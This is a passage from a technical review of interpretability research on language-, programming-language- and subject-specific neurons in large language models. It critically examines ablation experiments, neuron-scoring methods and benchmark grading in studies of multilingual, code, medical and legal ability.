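Language-specific neurons cluster in the first and last layers. Tang and colleagues explain this by proposing that the early neurons bring different languages into a common form and the late neurons turn the result into words of the right language. They gave Llama-2 70B the same questions in several languages and compared the vectors at each layer. The similarity between translations rises quickly in the first layers, peaks and then falls towards the output, so it is high where language-specific neurons are few.

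Tezuka and Inoue looked for neurons that do this work. For each layer they calculated two target points from parallel sentences. One is the average vector for the language, and the other is the average over both the language and English. They then scored each neuron by

score = similarity(r + c, target) − similarity(r, target)

where r is the residual stream just before the feed-forward block adds its output, c is the neuron's contribution, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If r is (1, 0) and the target lies in the direction (0, 1), the similarity is 0. A neuron that adds (0, 0.5) raises it to 0.45, so 0.45 is its score on that sentence. They averaged the scores over 1,000 sentences.

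The search for neurons that move towards the point shared with English covered layers 1 to 20, and the search for those that move towards the language's own point covered layers 21 to 32. The finding that the first type comes early and the second late is therefore partly a result of these ranges. However, the ranges don't explain why the second type sits mostly in the last layer.

In Llama-3-8B, zeroing the top 1,000 neurons of the first type, 0.2 percent of the total, largely removed the difference in similarity between pairs of sentences that were translations of each other and pairs that weren't. It also lowered question-answering scores. On questions that the intact model answered reasonably well, the average score fell from about 0.65 out of 1 by 0.49 in Italian, 0.41 in Dutch, 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it by at most 0.04.

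Italian and Dutch lost the most. If the damage came from failed conversion, Japanese and Korean should have lost the most, because they start furthest from English. Many of the neurons may instead be important for answering questions in any European language, including English. The results don't rule this out, because English was not tested.

Tezuka and Inoue also measured how closely each neuron's activation follows the language of the text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neurons that move representations towards the shared region scored 0.03 to 0.05 on average, except for Japanese at 0.16. Neurons that move them back to the language's region scored 0.16 to 0.25, and the top 100 of these scored up to 0.40. Tezuka and Inoue conclude that some of the language-specific neurons in earlier studies probably belong to this second type. This would explain the late clusters, because a neuron that steers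 the output towards Japanese vocabulary should rarely fire when the output is Dutch. Counting the neurons that appear in lists of both language-specific neurons and neurons of the second type would test this more directly.

### English in the middle, or concepts

Zhao and colleagues argue that models convert a question into English, work on it in English and convert the answer back. They applied the model's final output step to the vectors from each layer to see which tokens they would produce. For questions in other languages, the tokens were mostly non-English in the first layers, mostly English in the middle layers and mostly non-English again in the last layers. In a version of Llama with extensive further training on Chinese, the middle layers produced Chinese tokens instead.

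The rival view is that the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English because English dominated the training text. Martins and Dunn, who summarize both views, note that the dominant language need not be English. It is hard to distinguish the two views with the early-output test because it shows only the nearest token. If a vector for the concept of a cat had a similarity of 0.6 to the English token "cat" and 0.5 to the French "chat", the test would return "cat", even though the vector is only slightly closer to the English word.

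Zhao and colleagues looked for causal evidence by switching off neurons in one part of the network at a time. They divided the layers into three stages: understanding (the first eight layers of Vicuna and the first six of Mistral), task-solving (the middle layers) and generation (the last two layers of Vicuna and the last three of Mistral). They tested the models on reading questions (XQuAD), maths problems (MGSM), common-sense questions (X-CSQA) and summarisation (XLSum). For each test, the table gives scores before and after switching off a language's neurons, averaged over the languages tested.

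| Neurons switched off | Test | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, others | Mistral, English | Mistral, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Reading | 57.5 → 56.5 | 53.9 → 46.0 | 57.1 → 56.2 | 55.6 → 48.3 |
| Middle layers | Reading | 57.5 → 40.9 | 53.9 → 38.6 | 57.1 → 53.2 | 55.6 → 47.0 |
| Last layers | Reading | 57.5 → 57.9 | 53.9 → 52.8 | 57.1 → 56.4 | 55.6 → 54.6 |
| Middle layers | Maths | 20.4 → 7.2 | 13.1 → 3.4 | 46.0 → 38.2 | 26.3 → 18.4 |
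| All except middle attention | Maths | 20.4 → 19.0 | 13.1 → 7.8 | 46.0 → 46.2 | 26.3 → 18.3 |
| Middle attention | Common sense | 57.8 → 33.7 | 39.5 → 30.3 | 61.7 → 51.2 | 37.5 → 28.9 |
| Middle feed-forward | Common sense | 57.8 → 57.5 | 39.5 → 37.5 | 61.7 → 61.2 | 37.5 → 35.1 |
| Last layers | Summaries | 13.1 → 13.1 | 26.6 → 25.7 | 13.5 → 13.8 | 25.8 → 24.3 |

The early-layer result is the most convincing. Reading scores fell by more than seven points in other languages and by about one in English, as expected if those neurons help to convert foreign text. The choice of boundaries makes the result look slightly stronger than it is, because Zhao and colleagues picked the number of layers that best separated English from Chinese on the same test. With six early layers in Vicuna instead of eight, the Chinese score fell by 0.4 points instead of 10.6. But German and Spanish scores, which played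 no part in the choice, also fell in both models.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the middle-layer results as a sign that models reason in English through attention and draw on multilingual knowledge in the feed-forward blocks. It is hard to establish from their neurons that the reasoning is in English, because their selection rule doesn't compare languages. When they switched off the middle-layer neurons for Spanish in Vicuna, reading scores fell by about 28 points in English and 27 in Spanish. This shows that both languages depend on these neurons, but they could be handling English, concepts or something more basic, such as finding the relevant part of a passage.

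The maths result in Mistral is weaker still. Switching off random neurons from the middle layers lowered the English score from 46.0 to 39.2, almost as far as switching off the chosen ones, which lowered it to 38.2. Switching off the chosen neurons did clearly more harm only in the other languages, where the score was 18.4, compared with 24.0 for random ones. If all reasoning went through English, we would expect clear extra damage in English too.

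The evidence seems to fit the idea that models use a concept space biased towards English somewhat better than the idea that they translate literally into English. Tezuka and Inoue found that Japanese and Korean sentences move towards English in the middle layers but don't fully reach it. Tang and colleagues subtracted each language's average vector from its sentence vectors and added a target language's average. In Llama-2 70B, the sentences then matched their translations best when the target was English. In BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, several languages did about as well. This suggests that a sentence's vector is roughly a meaning plus an offset for its language, with English near the centre if most of the training text was English.

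A stricter test would use distinctions that English lacks. French has an informal and a formal word for "you". If the model translated French into English internally, the difference between them should be much weaker in the middle layers, unless the model stored it separately.

### Readable in every layer, but not by dedicated neurons

Martins and Dunn argue that no layer of Llama 3.2 1B is neutral between languages. In each of the three layers they report in detail (the first, eighth and last), at least 98 percent of sentences from the European Parliament were closest to the average for their own language, although the corpus contained the same sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French. Their classifier for 200 languages scored between 0.88 and 0.91 in every layer, where 1 is perfect. It scored highest in the first layer, and about as well in the middle layers as in the last.

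This is consistent with studies that found few language-specific neurons in the middle layers, because a classifier can combine many weak signals. Suppose each number in a vector has an average that differs between two languages by a fifth of the number's standard deviation, and the numbers vary independently. A classifier that uses one of them is right 54 percent of the time. With 100 it is right 84 percent of the time, and with 400 about 98 percent. No single number is specific to either language, and removing one would make almost no difference.

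The residual stream also carries information forward. A French word and its English translation enter the network as different vectors, and because each layer adds to the stream, the difference remains unless some layer cancels it. The language can therefore be identified in the middle layers even if the neurons there do nothing to preserve it. Martins and Dunn's averages make the language even easier to identify because they cover all the tokens in a sentence, most of which are typical of one language.

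Even if a classifier can read information from a model's vectors, the model may not use it. Armstrong and colleagues could identify the school subject of a question from the model's vectors more than 85 percent of the time, but no neuron had a share above 0.60 for any subject. Martins and Dunn say they looked at whole representations, not at the neurons or circuits behind them. Their result counts against the idea that the middle layers discard information about the input language, which a model needs to answer in that language, but it is compatible with a shared representation of meaning.

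### Why English has so few neurons

LAPE finds only 61 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, whether researchers compare English with six other languages or with twenty. When Gurgurov and colleagues raised the share of selected neurons from 1 to 5 percent, the English set grew only from 61 to 151, while the Spanish set grew from 298 to 1,717.

The method of Zhao and colleagues, which doesn't penalize sharing, finds the opposite, with English having by far the most neurons. This fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that English shares its neurons with almost every other language. Both views of the middle layers predict such sharing, since a neuron that handles English, or a concept close to English, would fire whatever language the text was in. Armstrong and colleagues switched off increasing numbers of the neurons they had picked for English, Spanish, Chinese and code. In all three of their models,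 damage grew more slowly for English than for the others, so English also seems to be less concentrated.

LAPE's cut-off at zero explains only part of the shortage of English neurons, since the distribution-aware method, which has no such cut-off, still finds about four times as many neurons for French as for English. The text may also contribute, because web pages and encyclopaedia articles in most languages contain English names, titles and quotations, while English pages contain much less Indonesian or Japanese. A neuron that fired only on English words would therefore fire occasionally in every corpus, which would raise its entropy. Removing the English passages from the other corpora and recomputing the scores would show how much this matters.

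## Code and programming languages

A model could have neurons for code in general, which respond to both Python and Java, and neurons for Java alone. Researchers find the first kind by comparing code with ordinary text, and the second by comparing Java with other programming languages.

### Code against ordinary text

The best evidence for general code neurons comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who zeroed the 2 percent of neurons with the highest code share in three models. As with their sets for natural languages, nearly all of the damage was to the target. But all their code is Python from MBPP, a collection of 974 short programming problems introduced in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). The neurons could therefore be specific to Python, and only a test on other programming languages could rule this out.

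*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* gives indirect evidence of a division between code and English. It applies LAPE to English and 11 programming languages together, in Llama 3.1 8B and in CodeLlama 7B, a version of Llama-2 trained much further on code. Switching off the English neurons hurt English but did little harm to code, although LAPE finds hardly any effective English neurons when it compares English with French or Chinese. This setup can't find neurons for code in general. A neuron that fires equally often on all 11 programming languages and never on English has an entropy of 2.40, close to the maximum of 2.48, so LAPE ranks it among the least specific.

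### Mathematics without the code neurons

Armstrong and colleagues tested their models on 150 maths problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems in English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Neurons switched off | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
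| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Switching off the code neurons lowered accuracy by 17.3, 24.0 and 16.0 points more than switching off random neurons. With 150 problems, a difference between two rows has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so all three differences are more than three standard errors from zero. The size of each difference is much less certain. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 95 percent interval is about 7 to 27 points.

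That interval doesn't account for variation between random sets, and only one random set was used per model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the random set raised accuracy by 5.3 points. Armstrong and colleagues say this makes their net figures for that model conservative, but a rise in the control's accuracy makes the net drop larger. The drop relative to the intact model is 12.0 points.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on code neurons rather than English ones. The code sets seem to contain neurons the models need for these problems, but those neurons may have little to do with reasoning. If digits made up 15 percent of the tokens in the code and 2 percent in each of the other three corpora, a neuron that fired only on digits would have a code share of 0.71. Operators and equals signs have the same effect. Programs and worked solutions also share a layout of short steps,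 each using the result of an earlier one. When Austin and colleagues labelled 100 MBPP problems, 58 were mathematical, such as calculating the volume of a sphere. Armstrong and colleagues included no maths text in their comparison, so a neuron that helps with arithmetic in any kind of text would tend to end up in the code set.

GSM8K scores can also change while the reasoning stays the same. Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, slightly strengthened the weights that mattered most for maths. The newly correct answers came mainly from correcting arithmetic slips. In one model, removing a few such weights raised the English score, mostly by improving answer format. Damaged models may also fail to stop writing. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed the 30 percent of neurons least selective for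 maths from a 7B maths model. Almost every answer then ended in a loop or ran on, although 69 percent were still correct. Armstrong and colleagues cut answers off at 256 tokens, so a model that started looping before it reached the result would have failed.

Experiments with training data also suggest that mathematical ability doesn't depend closely on code. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with and without standalone code, using the same number of training tokens. Including code changed the GSM8K score by only 0.4 percent and lowered scores on harder maths tests. Both training sets contained text that mixes code with explanations, which may account for benefits that earlier studies credited to code. A model trained on code and maths could still use the same neurons for both, but it evidently doesn't need standalone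 programs to learn grade-school maths.

On balance, shared digits, symbols and layout are the safer explanation. One could test this by giving the damaged models bare calculations such as 47 × 6. If accuracy fell as far as it did on the word problems, the damage would be to arithmetic. Another test would be to select the code neurons using only programs that handle text.

### Neurons for single programming languages

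For its LAPE comparison, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* used up to 50,000 GitHub files each in C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust. It selected 400 neurons per language, or 0.09 percent of the feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Zeroing a language's set raised perplexity mostly in that language. The gap in perplexity between the target and the other languages widened as the sets grew, but much less for Java, C#, C++ and HTML. In CodeLlama, the effects were small for every programming language, and with more than 12,500 neurons switched off, perplexity sometimes rose more in other languages than in the target. The paper suggests that programming languages share more neurons in CodeLlama because it was trained heavily on code.

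*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2026) tested whether models could still write working programs after neurons were zeroed. It used HumanEval-X, which has the same 164 problems in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts passed all its tests. LAPE did badly in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing the C++ neurons it found lowered the C++ score only from 47.6 to 45.9 percent, and zeroing the Java neurons raised the Java score from 49.4 to 51.5 percent.

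They therefore scored neurons by both activation and gradient:

score for a language = average over its code samples of |a| × |∂loss/∂a|

Here a is the activation. Unlike plain activation times gradient, this score ignores signs, so a neuron that makes predictions worse can score as high as one that improves them. Yin and colleagues kept a neuron if its highest score was at least 1.5 times its second highest, then took the top 1 percent. They also count outputs of the attention matrices as units, and their percentages imply about 1.37 million units in Llama-3.1-8B, three times the number of feed-forward neurons.

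The table shows the percentage of problems solved in the target language with the model intact, with that language's units zeroed, and with the same number of random units zeroed.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: units | Intact | Own set off | Random off | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: units | Intact | Own set off | Random off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 1,931 | 79.3 | 40.2 | 73.2 |
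| Java | 1,008 | 49.4 | 27.4 | 51.2 | 1,809 | 76.8 | 40.2 | 72.0 |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 | 9,400 | 76.8 | 43.9 | 54.9 |
| Go | 315 | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 | 6,110 | 71.3 | 4.3 | 58.0 |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9 | 23.2 | 40.2 | 1,463 | 98.2 | 79.9 | 94.5 |

Zeroing one language's neurons in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lowered scores by an average of 39 points in that language and 7 points in the others. The largest drops in non-target languages were in related ones. In both Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the C++ neurons lowered Java's score by about 18 points, while zeroing the Java neurons lowered C++'s by only 4 or 5. Zeroing the Python neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered JavaScript from 40.9 to 9.2 percent, almost as low as Python, but in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B it lowered JavaScript by only about a point.

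The number of units per language is hard to interpret. Python has almost 15 times as many units as Go in Llama-3.1-8B, which Yin and colleagues attribute to stronger activations on Python. Their score doesn't correct for such general differences between languages. If every neuron's gradient were 1.5 times as large on Python as on the other languages, a neuron with equal activation on all languages would count as Python-specific.

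Yin and colleagues also found 12,087 units in Llama-3.1-8B that scored highly on all five languages. Zeroing them reduced every score to zero, compared with 8 to 21 percent for random units. These might be general code neurons, but the model may also need them for ordinary text, which the test did not include.

### Perplexity and working programs

LAPE's neuron sets looked effective when measured by perplexity but ineffective when measured by working programs. Both results can be right because, as with multiple-choice tests, the loss can rise without changing the model's answer. Conversely, a small rise in average loss can break a program. If ablation lowers the probability of one token in a 100-token program from 0.9 to 0.001, the average loss rises by only 0.07 nats, but the program almost certainly fails.

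A sharp drop in the number of working programs can overstate how much ability a model has lost. Go's compiler rejects any program with an unused variable or import, so one repeated mistake of this kind could push the score towards zero even if the model could still solve the problems. Counting programs that don't compile separately from those that run but give wrong results would show whether the model has lost the ability to write valid code or to solve the problems.

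### Using the neurons in fine-tuning

Yin and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B further on one language at a time, updating only weights linked to that language's units. They describe updating whole modules, but they probably updated only the units' own weights, because the share of weights they report, 0.03 to 0.48 percent, works out at about 8,000 weights per unit. They compared this with LoRA, a standard method that trains small additional matrices, which here amounted to 0.53 percent of the weights.

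Training on Python raised the Python score from 36 to 46 percent, while LoRA raised it to 42. LoRA did better on JavaScript, raising the score from 38 to 52 percent, compared with 44 for the other method. The scores are all multiples of 2 percent, which suggests 50 problems per language, so the lead over LoRA on Python would be two problems.

The stronger result is reduced forgetting, with scores in the languages not used for training falling by an average of 2.6 percent of their original value, compared with 7.0 percent for LoRA. But changing fewer weights may be enough to explain this. A fair control would train the same number of randomly chosen units.

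### Java and C#

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* attributes the trouble with Java and C# to their similarity to other languages. It measured how often a program's vector was closer to its own translation than to any other program, using 581 programs, each written in seven languages. C# matched the other languages best overall, with Java and the rest of the C family close behind. *Beyond Language Boundaries* (Yun, Gu and colleagues, 2025) clustered a model's vectors for equivalent snippets in 19 languages, which did not include C#, and likewise found that Java groups with C, C++ and Swift.

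LAPE makes the problem worse. Suppose a neuron fires on 60 percent of Java tokens and 5 percent of tokens in each of the other 11 languages, including English, which gives it an entropy of 1.84. A neuron that fires on 60 percent of Java tokens, 55 percent of C# tokens and 5 percent in each of the other ten has an entropy of 1.79, so LAPE ranks it as more language-specific than the first. The Java and C# sets can then fill up with neurons needed for both languages.

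Yin and colleagues may have had more success with Java because they left out C#, so Java's closest relative in their comparison was C++. Their rule that the top score must be at least 1.5 times the second also excludes neurons that two languages share equally. Switching off their Java neurons might well damage C# too. Repeating the LAPE experiment without C# would show how much of Java's difficulty comes from including C#.

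### Syntax or programming concepts

Even if switching off a set of neurons harms a model's performance only on Java, those neurons may not be specific to Java's syntax. Programmers use languages for different purposes, and files from GitHub reflect this. If Java files define classes more often than Python files do, a neuron that responds to classes in any language can look like a Java neuron.

Comparing the same program in two languages, and two programs in the same language, helps separate neurons that follow a language from those that follow a programming concept. For example, if a neuron's average activation is 2.0 on Java and 0.2 on Python, whether the program uses recursion or a loop, it follows the language. If the average is instead 2.0 on recursive programs and 0.2 on loops in both languages, the neuron follows the concept. The 581 parallel programs would suit this test, but the LAPE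 study selected its neurons using unmatched files.

Ablation experiments need the same control. After zeroing the set of Java neurons, one could ask the model to write the same programs in Python and to predict the output of existing Java programs. If it still did both well but wrote Java that didn't compile, the set would mainly serve to produce Java syntax. If the model's programs with classes failed in every language that has them, the set would include neurons for the concept of a class.

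Neurons specific to one programming language may be tied to its syntax. In Llama 3.1 8B, the LAPE neurons specific to a single programming language are mostly in the last three layers, where the model predicts its next token. Yin and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, vectors for the same program in different languages are very similar and a simple classifier identifies syntax least accurately.

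Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, separated language from function by changing stored attention states rather than neurons. They took the difference between a model's states for two functions, averaged it over several programming languages and added it to the state for a prompt in a language they had left out. Three strong open models then usually wrote the new function in the prompt's language. Adding separate changes for function and language also usually worked when the prompt specified neither. The researchers tested only four tasks, chosen because the models could solve them without looking back at the description. The separation was also incomplete, because when they asked for Java and added a change towards iteration taken from Haskell, a functional language, the model wrote valid Java in a Haskell-like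 style.

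## Medicine, law, mathematics and other subjects

Texts on medicine and law can be in the same language and use mostly the same words, so neurons specific to a subject are harder to identify than neurons specific to Chinese or Java. Researchers disagree about whether models have such subject neurons. Armstrong and colleagues looked for neurons specific to four groups of school subjects and found none. Three other studies from 2026 switched off small sets of neurons and report large drops in performance on the subject or kind of reasoning they targeted. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies scored neurons, defined a domain and graded the damaged models.

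### The null result

Armstrong and colleagues sorted about a thousand multiple-choice questions into four groups: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They used the same three models and share score as for languages, with a share of 0.25 meaning no preference. None of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 0.60 for any group, and in every model 99 percent of neurons had shares of 0.388 or less. Yet a classifier could identify a question's group from a model's vectors more than 85 percent of the time.

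Armstrong and colleagues conclude that specialized neurons form only where the training data was "modular at the token level". They reason that each training step mainly changes the parameters that affected the predictions on the current text. Chinese and English share few tokens, so training on Chinese keeps changing one group of neurons and mostly leaves the neurons for English alone. Over billions of tokens, the neurons for Chinese become specialized. Biology and physics questions share their grammar and much of their vocabulary, so training on them changes largely the same neurons.

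This is plausible, but they did not vary the training data to test it, and one result from Zhou and colleagues fits it poorly. In six mixture-of-experts models, Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons using only the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in all their samples of chat, code, maths, medicine and Chinese. Two samples from the same domain still shared far more top neurons than two from different domains. The gap was 37 to 43 percentage points, compared with 43 to 51 when they used all tokens. So which neurons respond to a word depends partly on its context. However, the contexts included Chinese and code, which differ more from each other than biology and physics do.

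The share score also makes it hard for a neuron to count as specific to a subject. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2.0 in size on medical terms and 0.2 on all other tokens. If medical terms make up 10 percent of the tokens in biomedical questions and none elsewhere, the neuron averages 0.38 on biomedicine and 0.2 on each of the other groups. Its biomedical share is only 0.39, although it detects medical terms very well. For the share to reach 0.60, medical terms would have to make up 39 percent of the tokens in biomedical questions. A neuron that responds in the same way to Chinese has a share of 0.77, because nearly every token in a Chinese text is Chinese.

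The groups overlap as well. Elementary science includes biology, so a biology neuron would have to split its share between two groups.

The ablation results count less against domain-specific neurons than the shares do. Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the 2 percent of neurons with the highest share for each group. Depending on the model, accuracy on the target group fell by an average of 0.121 to 0.181 more than with random neurons, and accuracy on the other groups fell by 0.031 to 0.076 more. These are presumably fractions, so the differences would be 12 to 18 percentage points on the target group and 3 to 8 on the others. Each group has about 250 questions, so one answer changes its accuracy by 0.4 points.

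They describe this damage as flat and say that on-target damage was at most 2.4 times off-target damage in any model. That limit doesn't fit their own ranges. One model averaged 0.031 off-target and at least 0.121 on-target, a ratio of at least 3.9. In every model, the sets did at least 4.5 points more damage to their own group than to the others.

The pattern is still much weaker than for languages. Zeroing the elementary-science set hurt performance on all four groups, and with so few questions and only one random set, the smaller gaps could be noise. The result rules out neurons that are active almost only on one of these subject groups, but some sets of neurons could still matter more to one subject than to another.

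### Law, medicine and five other tasks

Onami and colleagues tested seven models on seven tasks. Three of the tasks were multiple-choice law tests: LexEval on Chinese law, part of LexGLUE on US law and LEXam on Swiss law. The others were MedQA (medical exam questions), PIQA (physical common sense), GSM8K (maths) and translation. For each task they zeroed the top 0.5 percent of units, ranked by activation times gradient, and the score on that task fell close to zero in nearly every case. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the MedQA score fell from 68.2 to 0.3 percent, but was 69.4 percent when they zeroed random units.

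The effect on the other six tasks depended on the model. The table shows how much each model's sets overlapped and whether the damage was mostly limited to the task.

| Model | Units per set | In all seven sets | Percent of set | Damage mostly limited to the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 5.7 | No |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 5.6 | No |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14.0 | Yes |
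| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7.3 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 19.6 | For maths and US law |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 36.9 | For maths only |

When Onami and colleagues left the shared units on, the damage was mostly limited to the targeted task in all seven models. This is their best evidence for task-specific neurons. In Qwen3-8B, leaving on just 316 units reduced the number of ruined tasks from nearly all to one. But the number of shared units doesn't explain which models needed this step, since Gemma-3-12B has proportionally more of them than either Qwen3 model. Zeroing only the shared units would show how much of the general damage comes from losing them.

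The results also depend on the size of the sets. At 1 percent, scores fell to nearly zero on all tasks, whichever task the neurons came from. At 0.3 percent, the damage was selective for only one or two tasks in each of five models. Onami and colleagues chose 0.5 percent because task-specific neurons showed up most clearly there, so their main results come from the most favourable of the three settings.

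GPT-OSS-20B may not be comparable with the other models. It is a mixture-of-experts model with about 2.2 million neurons in its experts, and 0.5 percent of those alone would be about 11,000. Its set has only 1,305 neurons, which suggests that the scoring left out the neurons inside the experts.

The three law tests shared relatively many units, and in three models zeroing the units for one law test tended to lower scores on the other two slightly. Onami and colleagues suggest that some neurons are used for law across countries. However, in four models the law units also overlapped substantially with those for MedQA and PIQA. All five tests are multiple-choice, whereas maths and translation require the model to write out an answer, so the overlap could come from the answer format.

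### Scores below chance

Each PIQA question has two options, so guessing would score about 50 percent. After Onami and colleagues zeroed the PIQA units, six of the seven models scored below 2.5 percent. Most likely, these models no longer gave answers in a form that the grading accepted, because they would have needed to know the right answers to choose the wrong option almost every time.

A score on such a test is the product of two things:

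score = share of answers in a valid form × accuracy on those answers

Suppose an intact model scores 68 percent on a four-option test and the damaged one scores 0.3 percent. The damaged model might give valid answers to 1.2 percent of the questions, all of them guesses, or it might give valid answers to only 0.44 percent and still know as much as before. Both cases produce the same score, so a fall to nearly zero is weaker evidence of lost knowledge than a fall to 25 percent would be.

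The scoring method favours neurons that keep the answer in the right form, because it measures how much a neuron raises the probability of the right answer. If the answer is a single letter, a neuron that makes the model reply with a letter raises the probability of the right letter on questions in any subject. In Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the selected neurons are also concentrated in the parts of attention that determine which earlier tokens the model reads from. Zeroing those neurons could stop the model from finding the question or the instructions.

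Some models scored far below chance before any units were zeroed. Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.8 percent on PIQA, and GPT-OSS-20B scored 5.0 percent on MedQA. Zeroing random units, which served as the control, raised the score in 19 of the 49 combinations of model and task, and in 13 of them by more than 10 points. On Swiss law, it raised Qwen3-8B from 14.2 to 43.6 percent and lowered Llama-3.1-8B from 35.0 to 9.8. Onami and colleagues say that zeroing random units leaves performance almost unchanged, which is true of Qwen3-14B on most tasks but not of most models on the law tests. Zeroing random units can't give a model knowledge of Swiss law, so the rises probably come from a change in how it answers.

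Zhou and colleagues examined one such change in Qwen1.5-MoE on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research to be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". The intact model said "maybe" to 472 of 500 questions and scored 14.6 percent. Zeroing the neurons most active on medical text raised the score to 35.4 percent, because the model then said "no" to 481 questions. Always saying "yes" would have scored 55.2 percent. Zhou and colleagues rightly excluded the model's PubMedQA result from their comparison.

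Han and colleagues found another cause of below-chance scores in GPT-2, a small older model. They counted an item as correct only if the model preferred the right answer on both prompts in a contrasting pair, so random guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-2 scored 3 to 9 percent on their reasoning tasks because it tended to prefer the same answer on both prompts.

One remedy is to take the permitted answer to which the model gives the highest probability, even if its most likely output is something else. Armstrong and colleagues graded their subject tests this way, so a model that had merely stopped replying with a letter would have kept its score. This difference in grading could partly explain why they found moderate damage while Onami and colleagues found near-total collapse. A damaged model might still pick one letter too often, so the order of the options should also vary.

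### Kinds of reasoning

Han and colleagues studied 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They used minimal pairs to select the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task, then intervened on those neurons while the model did a different task. Averaged over six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 25.9 points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

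Like activation patching, this intervention replaces each neuron's activation with its value from the other prompt in the pair. This does more than switch the neuron off, because it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues also set the activations to zero in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in points, for both interventions.

| Source of the neurons | Swapped, same domain | Swapped, other domains | Zeroed, same domain | Zeroed, other domains |
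|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The swapped columns are averages over all six models. Zeroing did far less damage, but in every row it still did more damage within the domain than outside it. For social reasoning, the difference in the six-model averages was not statistically significant.

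Selectivity depended on the number of neurons swapped. In Qwen2.5-32B, swapping the top 0.05 percent did 12.9 times as much damage within the domain as outside it. With the top 5 percent, the ratio fell to 2.6 because the damage to other domains grew from 1.2 to 16.6 points. Armstrong and colleagues used 2 percent for their subject sets, so they might have found sharper differences with smaller sets.

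Some of the damage within domains may occur because some tasks are nearly the same. The formal tasks include the same kinds of sums in digits and in words, and three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". Seven of the nine physical tasks share a prompt with two worked examples, and three of the nine social tasks use a similar one. These prompts might also explain why physical and social reasoning affected other domains more than language did.

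Han and colleagues checked whether similar prompts could produce the pattern. They grouped the tasks automatically and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, while the best of four measures of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. But this effect was much smaller with a measure based on whole sentences (0.14) than with the three based on single words or tokens (0.38 to 0.47), so prompt similarity probably accounts for some of the sharing. These checks cover which neurons the tasks share, but not the damage. Two physical tasks don't use the common prompt, so measuring the damage between those two and the other seven would be a cleaner test.

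The study provides good evidence that skills such as arithmetic and grammatical agreement depend on largely different neurons. It provides much less evidence about medicine or law, where a model needs many separate facts as well as a few general skills.

### Medicine without a comparison

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, recorded which neurons were active when general-purpose and medical versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 processed 100 million tokens of medical research articles. Zeroing the top 1 percent of the neurons they identified lowered performance on medical tests by 20 percent on average. Zeroing the top 5 percent lowered it by 62.6 percent, and zeroing all of them lowered it by 93 percent.

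They conclude that the neurons are useful for medical tasks, which is surely true. But they selected the neurons using only medical text, and for this ablation their main text reports no scores outside medicine and no comparison with randomly chosen neurons. Many of the neurons may be active on any English text. The largest drop also looks like general damage to the model. A 93 percent fall from an accuracy of 75 percent would leave about 5 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing on a four-option test, although their average also includes tasks where the model writes longer answers.

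Tanwar and colleagues found that medical and general models in the same family had about the same share of active neurons in each layer, and mostly the same neurons were active. They had expected the medical models to have more active neurons, because those models might contain more specialized ones. Further training on medicine therefore seems to improve a model without activating many new neurons.

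### Content and format in mixture-of-experts models

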